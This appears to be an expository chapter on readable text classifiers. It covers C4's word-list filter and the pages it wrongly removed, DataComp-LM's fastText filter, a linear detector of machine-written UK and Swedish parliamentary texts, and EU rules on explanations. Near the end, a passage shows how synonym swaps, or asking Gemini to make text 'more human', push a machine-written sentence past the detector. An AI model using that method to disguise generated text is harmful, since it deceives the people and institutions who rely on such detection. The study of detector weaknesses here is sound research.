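In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without this filter. They grouped a sample of the discarded pages by vocabulary, and only 31% were in groups largely about sex. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "lesbian" or "gay". It also discarded 42% of the pages whose most likely dialect was African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English,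 compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English.

The filter's rule is so easy to read that anyone with the list can predict exactly what happens to a page, which meets even Lipton's strict standard of simulatability. But the list doesn't show who uses the words or why, and that determined which pages the filter blocked. Someone reading "sex" on the list might think of pornography and forget about sex education.

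The effect of discarding a page for a single match is also hard to foresee. Suppose harmless pages contain one listed word per 10,000 words on average. If these words occur independently, a 500-word page has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. The rule therefore removes a much larger share of long harmless pages than of short ones, even though length is not one of its criteria.

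Dodge and colleagues found the harm by examining the discarded pages, and the same method would work for a neural filter. A readable word list helps more with fixing the filter than with finding the harm. A developer can delete "sex" from the list or require several matches, and can tell in advance which pages each change will bring back. To fix a neural filter, the developer would have to collect new examples, retrain the filter and check the result.

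Many newer filters use trained classifiers instead of fixed lists. The 2024 paper DataComp-LM, which describes another collection of web text, compared several filters by training language models on the pages that each one kept. A simple fastText classifier led to better language models than a classifier based on neural text embeddings or a language model prompted to judge each page. The fastText classifier also needs little enough computation to run on billions of pages.

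Such a filter is only partly readable because fastText hashes its n-grams. The word weights also show only what separates the two sets of training examples. For DataComp-LM, the good examples were mostly answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit, and the others were ordinary web pages. A high weight therefore means that a word is typical of those answers and explanations, not necessarily that it is a sign of quality. As with C4, finding out what the filter discards still requires looking at the discarded pages.

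### Finding machine-written text in parliament

If a program flags someone's text as written by a language model, that person will want to know why. Wahde and colleagues developed a linear classifier for such uses, and first used it in 2024 to separate transcripts of speech from written text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish one.

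The dictionary consists of single words and two-word sequences. Each atom starts with the weight

w = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ is how often it occurs in the machine-written training texts and c₀ how often it occurs in the human ones. An atom that occurs 30 times in machine-written texts and 10 times in human ones starts at 20/40 = 0.5. The program then classifies all the training texts and corrects the weights. If it wrongly flags human texts that contain this atom four times in total, and makes no other mistakes on texts with the atom, the error is 4/40 = 0.1. The program subtracts a fraction of this error from the weight and repeats the process. It keeps the version that does best on a separate set of validation texts.

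The training data included 1,400 human texts per language, nearly all from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Gemini summarized each text and then wrote a new one from the summary. For the UK, GPT-5 mini wrote half of the machine-written texts instead. Both classes therefore cover the same subjects, so the classifier can't simply learn that one class mentions taxes or schools more often. Generating the texts this way also avoids the main flaw of the fake-news dataset ISOT, where each class came from different publishers.

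The classifier correctly labelled 95.0% of the UK test paragraphs and 97.2% of the Swedish ones. These figures may be a little high because the researchers shuffled the paragraphs before dividing them, so paragraphs from one text could appear in both the training and test sets. They didn't test a neural network on the same texts, but they accept that one might do slightly better. Suvanto (2025) reports in her thesis, *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, that an improved version of the classifier approaches the accuracy of pretrained networks on other tasks.

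The researchers then applied the classifier to parliamentary texts from 2021 onwards. They classified each text as a whole and separately flagged texts with at least one paragraph that looked machine-written. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged. Swedish sessions begin in the autumn of the year shown.

| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
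| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 2026, to April | 2.1 | 15.5 | | |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so everything flagged in the first row is almost certainly a false alarm. Only one whole text per country was flagged in that row. None of the texts disclosed the use of a language model.

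The rise in Sweden is hard to explain without language models. The UK figures are less clear. The share of texts flagged as a whole hardly changed until 2025, then jumped in the first four months of 2026. The share of texts with a flagged paragraph rose every year, but it started at 2.4%, so some of the 15.5% in 2026 must be false alarms. We don't know how many, because new subjects and changes in style since 2020 could have made false alarms more common. Politicians may also have picked up phrases from chatbots without using one to write the text.

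### What the weights showed

Human authors in the UK Parliament tended to write "UK", while the language models tended to write "United Kingdom". The classifier treated "constructive" as evidence that a text was machine-written, and "there", as in "there was", as evidence that a human wrote it. None of these words would be suspicious by itself, and Suvanto and colleagues stress that a decision usually depends on many small weights. Their program colours each word by its weight and draws arcs for the two-word sequences. Unlike a LIME explanation, this picture shows the exact weights that the classifier added up.

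This could help an innocent politician somewhat. If most of the score came from "United Kingdom" and other stock phrases, the politician could show that their party had used the same phrases for years. But the weights can't prove who wrote the text, and earlier drafts would be better evidence. The study doesn't describe anyone using the weights to contest an accusation.

The researchers also tested whether synonyms could get one machine-written sentence past the classifier, which labels text as machine-written if it scores zero or higher. The original sentence scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and replacing six more words, such as "partners" with "allies" and "constructive" with "vital", lowered it to 2.94. Because this is still above zero, the researchers conclude that synonyms are not enough to escape detection in this case.

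Seven replacements cut the sentence's score by almost four fifths, to 2.94. The search for machine-written paragraphs in UK texts left those scoring between −5 and 5 unclassified to avoid false alarms, so the edited sentence would have escaped it. Someone with the full table of weights could choose the replacements with the largest effect, and a program could do so automatically. People can also succeed without the table. When asked to make the text more human, Gemini produced a much shorter version that scored about −0.3.

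### What the law asks for

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't generally require a model they can read. Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement covers software that screens job applications, for example, but not an ordinary spam filter. The article doesn't specify whether the system must be a linear model or can be a neural network with a good explanation.

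Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires an online platform to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes a user's post. The platform must state whether it used automated means and which legal rule or term of service the post broke. A list of the words that raised the post's score would not be enough, because it doesn't identify that rule.

The General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to requiring readable models. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on people, Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case (C-203/22) that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly how the person's data affected the result.

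By that standard, publishing a table of 100,000 word weights would not be a sufficient explanation, although it describes the classifier completely. A short account of the words that decided one person's case might be sufficient. A company could easily produce an exact account of this kind for a linear classifier. For a neural network, it would need a post-hoc method whose accuracy it could defend if challenged. The law therefore gives companies a practical reason to prefer readable models for such decisions, although it does not require them.
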